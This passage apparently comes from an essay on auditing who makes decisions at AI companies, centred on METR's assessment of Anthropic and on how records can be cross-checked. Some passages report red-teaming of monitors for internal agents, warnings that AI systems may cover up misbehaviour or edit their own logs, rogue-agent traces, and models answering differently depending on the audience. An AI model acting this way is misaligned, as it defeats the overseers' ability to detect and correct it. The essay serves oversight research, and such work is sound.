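The criminal investigation has not resolved the matter. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites an anonymous source who said prosecutors had dropped it because they could not find a legal basis to continue. A senior official, also anonymous, told CNN that the investigation was still open and that prosecutors were examining whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorised (Rabinowitz and Reid, 2026, *Justice Department autopen investigation isn’t over yet, official says*). The official accepted that presidents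 may use an autopen for pardons.

### Ranking the evidence

Some evidence is easier to stage than other evidence, that is, to produce so that a decision looks different from what it was. Staging is hardest when many people hold copies, when the record comes from before anyone expected a dispute, and when faking it would be costly. On that basis a rough order, from hardest to easiest, would be:

| Evidence | Why it is hard to stage | What it misses |
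|---|---|---|
| Drafts with timestamps | Several people hold copies made before the dispute | Spoken instructions, and whether the decision-maker read the draft |
| Access logs | Software records them automatically | Whether the person understood the file, or read it on paper |
| Refusals and reversals | A real refusal costs somebody time, money or goodwill | Proposals that nobody made because they expected a refusal |
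| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and lawyers can compare witnesses | What witnesses forget or decline to answer |
| Leaks | The leader did not choose to release them | Papers that the leaker held back |
| Later recollection | Very little makes it hard | Whatever the speaker has forgotten or would rather not mention |

Drafts are the first records to check because they can show how a decision changed and who changed it. Investigators learned from drafts that the legal warning about Robodebt disappeared between February and March 2015. Anyone faking that history afterwards would have had to alter copies in two departments and two ministers' offices. A timestamp on one person's computer is much weaker evidence because that person may be able to change it.

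Access logs are just as hard to forge but easier to game. An officer who knows that her manager checks them can open every file without reading any. The logs are most useful for proving that something did not happen, or that it happened when it should not have. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that in June 2026 a judge in Maryland upheld her order for an inquiry into allegations that DOGE had continued to access Social Security data after she told it to stop. Complete logs could show who opened those records and when, but not who had told those people to open them.

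A refusal is direct evidence that a person's judgement changed the result. If Biden had crossed out three names on a list of prisoners, that page would be better evidence of who decided than his signature on all the other pages. But leaders can arrange to refuse a few proposals that nobody cares about, so an investigator should look for refusals that had a real downside.

Sworn testimony is the only item on the list that allows follow-up questions. Much of what the public knows about the struggle over OpenAI's board comes from it. Its value depends on having other evidence to check it against. Without the February minute, the Commission might have found Morrison's evidence about averaging hard to challenge. Testimony that harms the witness, such as Robert's admission of private misgivings, should rank above testimony that protects the witness.

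Leaks rank low because the leaker chooses what to release. The Biden documents reached reporters during an investigation by his successor's administration, so papers that supported Biden may have been less likely to come out. A leaked email may still be as authentic as one a court obtains, and a complete set of leaked drafts would rank near the top.

Recollections come last because the speaker can adapt them to whatever is already public. Biden gave his interview about six months after leaving office, when Republicans were already investigating him. He probably knew more than anyone about what he had decided, but he would have had the same reason to say "I made every decision" if aides had made some of them.

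The order would change if officials learned to expect an investigation. They could discuss sensitive matters by phone, or leave legal advice in draft so that nobody has to act on it. An agency that wants others to believe its account can make this harder by deciding in advance which records officials must keep for each decision. A missing record would then count against the agency, because its own rules required it.

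## What outside assessors can establish

Courts and inquiries usually study past decisions that someone regrets. An assessor invited by an organisation can study decisions as people make them, but cannot force anyone to hand over documents. What the assessor learns about who decides therefore depends on the access the organisation allows.

### Six levels of access

The table runs from the weakest access to the strongest. The claims in the last column are invented examples of what an AI company might say.

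| Access | What it could confirm | A claim it could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Who has formal authority under the company's rules | "We have never changed who approves a release", if an older policy names someone else |
| Interviews | Whom staff treat as the decision-maker | "Everyone here knows that the safety committee decides" |
| Selected documents | How one decision went | "A person approves every training run", if a file shows one that nobody approved |
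| Full logs | How often an approval came before the action | "Approval always comes first" |
| Live tests | Whether reviewers catch planted errors, and whether an order to stop works | "We can halt any agent within minutes" |
| Presence when people decide | Whether the person with the final say asked questions or changed the proposal | "The board examined the risks in detail" |

Outside assessors can refute a claim of human control more easily than they can confirm it. If leaders say that people approve every training run, a single document may be enough to disprove the claim by showing one unapproved run. Confirming it takes a complete set of records and a reason to believe the set is complete.

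The order is only approximate. Someone who attends ten meetings but sees no logs will miss decisions made elsewhere, and executives who dislike being observed can settle a matter before the meeting. Documents may also be of little use without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing.

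METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has run live tests at two companies. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026, in which one of its staff attacked part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and a similar one at OpenAI in October with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which is good evidence against any claim that the monitors catch everything. However, the exercises tested only software and did not test the managers who act on its warnings.

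### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR more access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and answered questions. METR said afterwards that its own practices would not be robust against a developer who tried to game the review.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating its own research and judged that the account did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Assessors can find such faults by reading a report closely, but finding them does not establish whether the report's conclusion is true.

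The most extensive assessment so far, METR's assessment of Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something might soon slow it down. None of these questions was about who authorises a training run or a release.

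In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's description of its access. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, records of which employees had contributed to progress, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

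METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

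METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. This applies Dahl's comparison to speed by estimating how much AI speeds up the work. It doesn't show whether people or agents chose which experiments to run, because the same acceleration could occur either way.

#### What it found about control

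Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is the finding closest to the question of who decides. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* restated it as human researchers "remain in control of the process", which goes further than METR's finding. In Anthropic's own trial, an agent that only assisted still determined most of the analysts' choices.

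Interviews are also a weak way to find out how much people rely on AI. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these estimates very little weight, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If researchers can't reliably estimate how much faster they work, they may also be unreliable at remembering whether an idea was theirs or the agent's.

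METR learned more from Anthropic's private documents than the company had made public. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

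METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only a reader with both versions could have seen that the public one sounded more definite. Comparing them does not show who chose the firmer wording. An assessor would have needed the drafts to find that out.

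### What Anthropic redacted

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use METR's assessment to argue that voluntary arrangements will not be enough in the long run. They write that "most of the decisive evidence" in the assessment was redacted and that a planned check of the computing power devoted to safety was "removed from scope midway".

METR supports the point about redactions, writing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Apollo's word "decisive" is a little stronger than METR's wording, since METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did see the evidence, though Apollo's sentence might suggest otherwise, and it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. The redactions mainly affected everyone else, who must take METR's judgement on trust. Infobae reports that METR concedes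 the published assessment is not transparent about the evidence.

The claim about the safety check rests on Apollo's account of METR's work. Apollo does not say who dropped the check or why. This matters because METR may have run out of time, or Anthropic may have withheld the data. Dropping a check can do more damage than redacting its result. METR read the redacted evidence and could warn readers that its conclusions relied on it, but nobody outside Anthropic can draw a conclusion from a check that never took place.

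The loss is awkward because Anthropic had promoted this kind of figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow, including how a company allocates its computing power, and says that outside evaluators will monitor them. That allocation is also useful evidence of who has effective authority. If a board declares safety research a priority but the share of computing power given to that research never rises, someone other than the board is setting the priorities.

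Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable defence of withholding training methods, but it would not justify withholding the names of the people who approved a training run, the dates of approval or the number of proposals they rejected, because none of this would help a rival build a better model.

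### Records that nobody hands over

An assessor can check every record a company supplies and still not know which records are missing. Suppose a company carried out 200 large training runs last year but approved only 180 of them. It gives the assessor 180 approval forms, each signed and dated before the run began. The assessor finds perfect compliance and cannot discover the 20 unapproved runs by examining the forms more closely.

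METR knew it was missing some relevant information. In the text that thezvi quotes, it says that Anthropic withheld such information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers also spent substantial time collecting and analyzing data for the project. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration, so their help was valuable. But an assessor who relies on two employees to find the data is limited to what they know about and think relevant, and they could leave out something important in good faith.

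AI agents can create gaps too. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems may begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect their recording tools as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent can edit the log of its own actions, a company might hand over a false log in good faith.

If an assessor has two lists of the same events from different sources, they can estimate how many events are on neither. Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the lists and m the number of events on both. If an event's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, the total number is roughly:

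N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a company's meeting minutes list 40 large training runs. Researchers, asked separately, name 30, of which 24 are in the minutes. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The two lists together contain only 46 different runs, so about four are probably missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but a manager who keeps a run out of the minutes may also tell staff not to mention it. The true number of missing runs would then be higher than the estimate.

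Records held by another company give firmer evidence. Suppose a cloud provider billed an AI company for 100 million hours of computing, but the logs the AI company gave an assessor account for only 92 million. The assessor would not know what happened in the other eight million hours but would know to ask about them. The AI company would have difficulty hiding the gap because it did not write the invoice.

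### Matching one record against another

Suppose an AI company says, "Our chief scientist approves every training run that costs more than $10 million." An assessor picks one run and looks it up in four places.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting records | The chief scientist approved the run on 14 May | Whether she had read the proposal |
| System permissions | Forty engineers and two AI agents could start a run of this size without her | Whether any of them did |
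| Computing logs | The run started on 11 May from an agent's account | Who told the agent to start it |
| Staff interviews | Her deputy says she agreed by telephone on 10 May | Whether the deputy remembers correctly |

The meeting records alone would have confirmed the company's claim. Together with the computing logs, they suggest that the chief scientist approved a run three days after it began. The deputy's story could explain this, so before telling her what the deputy said, the assessor should ask her when she agreed. A message from 10 May that mentions the call would be even better evidence.

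Whatever happened on the telephone, the permissions show that the system did not make anyone wait for her. The rule works only if 40 engineers and the people supervising two agents choose to follow it. If the system required her personal key to start any run of that size, the assessor would have much better reason to believe the company's claim about runs nobody has examined. She could still lend her key to the deputy, so the assessor would want to know where and when it was used.

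The computing logs could also show whether people avoid the rule by splitting work into smaller runs. For example, eight $9 million runs on the same model in one month would each be below the limit. There might be a good technical reason for this, and the researchers should be able to explain it.

Even if every record agrees, the chief scientist may only have ratified the proposal. Signs that she decided include questions she asked beforehand, changes she made and runs she refused. The assessor could also plant flaws in proposals to test whether the staff who vet them for her notice. Attending the meeting would help, though most people read more carefully when an assessor is in the room.

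Few assessors get the access that these checks require. But METR had what it called "unprecedented" access to Anthropic's internal data. It had figures on computing power, records of who contributed to progress, and interviews. With the same access, a team asking different questions could have learned a good deal about who authorises large training runs at Anthropic.

### What outsiders can find without access

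Outside assessors can learn more from public evidence about what AI systems do than about who put them to work. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found early traces of rogue agents and hacking attempts on urlquery.net, a public service that scans websites, according to a report listed by Pistillo and colleagues. Such traces can reveal an incident that a company has not disclosed, but not whether a manager had approved the agent's task or somebody had switched off its monitor.

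Outsiders can also measure how quickly public models improve, but the most capable models may not be public. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Thezvi thinks someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump.

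Outsiders also can't safely assume that a public model gives them the same advice it gives the company's executives. Transluce gave models the same task but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. Krywko reports that the models answered more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically, when told they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an outside researcher who asks a model whether it is safe to release may still get a different answer from the one the chief executive received.

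Outsiders can learn more about authority from company filings, court testimony and old policies. These show who elects Anthropic's directors and what OpenAI's directors say they were not told. But most of this evidence covers formal powers or old disputes. For a recent decision at a company that isn't being sued, outsiders usually have only the company's own account.

### Who does the checking, and on what terms

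In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to have outsiders assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep the pledge whether they hired demanding or lenient assessors.

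Anthropic has gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to work inside the company with access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team has six people and describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators under similar arrangements, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

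McCandlish says that METR's study of acceleration is separate from this programme and began well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for that study, but for the embedded team it may redact only narrowly defined categories and cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic keeps to the new terms, future reports should contain more evidence than the one published in November.

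The embedded team still cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Keeping legal advice private is normal, but that advice can be central to questions of authority. A law firm wrote the draft advice that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful. In Murati's account of how an OpenAI model skipped a safety review, the key question was whether the company's lawyers had cleared it. An evaluator who could not see legal advice might have missed the most important document in both cases. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting evaluators see when lawyers gave advice and to whom, without showing them what it said.

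METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors are in a somewhat stronger position. They work for the government and can demand records by law, and a bank cannot replace an inspector it dislikes.

### Checks on models and checks on decisions

Most of these arrangements concern how dangerous a model is and how well a company guards it. A company could pass such an assessment while its executives approved whatever their agents proposed. Anthropic's three proposed measures cover how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes, but not who makes the final decisions. METR's embedded team may publish findings about the company's "practices", which could include how it approves training runs and releases if METR chooses to examine that process.

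California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, focuses on catastrophic risk but also bears on who makes decisions. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively themselves. It also forbids materially false statements about whether they follow the framework. A company that named one official as the decision-maker and then let somebody else decide could be breaking the law. However, SB 53 as passed does not require an outside audit, so the state might never find out unless an employee reported it.

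Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to disclose how much decision-making they have handed to AI. A Californian state agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, but these describe who does the work rather than who makes the decisions. Apollo wants CAISI, an American government centre for AI standards, to draw up a common reporting format, and wants independent assessors or officials to check what companies report. Companies would have to describe every instance in which an AI agent made a decision reserved for people. This requirement is useful because it covers specific events, so an assessor who found an unreported one in the logs could show that the company had broken it.

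Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that outsiders are ready to audit AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that the science is too young to settle what they should measure. Her argument is persuasive for a claim such as "this model is unlikely to escape human control", but weaker for one such as "no run above this size starts without this person's approval", which the right logs could prove false. Who approves what is one of the easier things to audit at an AI company, so a government could start its audits there.

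### Whether the assessors are independent

METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. The companies do give it access and free use of their models, which METR's *Featured Research* says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's survival does not seem to depend on any one company's money, but Anthropic could end its most important project by withdrawing access.

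Friendship with staff may be a greater danger to assessors' independence than money. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that putting evaluators at desks among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made a similar point about Friday drinks. Yet he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, and it is hard to see how they could have that access without getting to know the staff. Rotating the evaluators every few months would help, but it would replace them just as they began to understand the company.

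METR's record is some evidence of its independence. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. The May criticism is the better evidence, because a poorly argued risk report gives investors no reason to buy shares. The November finding is less clearly against Anthropic's interest, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors may have been pleased to read that it was improving its models twice as fast.

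Desai's complaint about the accord also comes from an interested party. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and she recommends accreditation "where appropriate". Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring hers more customers. But anyone can check whether the accord defines independence, whatever her motives for criticising it. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. Accreditation can show that a firm follows proper procedures, but it does not remove the firm's incentive to please a client it hopes to keep. Having a regulator choose the assessor, or paying assessors from a fund that all the companies contribute to, would do more to reduce that incentive.

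#### What directors must do with a finding

An assessment may have some force even when the company chose the assessor, because directors who receive it can no longer claim they didn't know what it found. Under the accord, an independent committee of the board is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated in Delaware. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, courts there have held that directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks or knowingly ignore warnings.

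In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Inspectors had reported problems to managers, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them. An assessor who finds that executives approve agents' proposals without reading them should therefore send the finding to the directors as well as the executives. The board's minutes would then show what the directors knew and what they did about it.

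This duty is weaker than it sounds. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, and such cases are notoriously hard to win. Directors also have to respond to a warning, but they don't have to agree with it. A board could read that its executives ratify most of what agents propose, discuss this for an hour, record its reasons for changing nothing, and still meet the duty.

The duty may even discourage companies from having their decision-making assessed. If a finding creates a legal risk for directors and ignorance mostly does not, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to limit the assessment to its models and security. A law requiring assessors to cover who authorises training runs and releases would remove that option.
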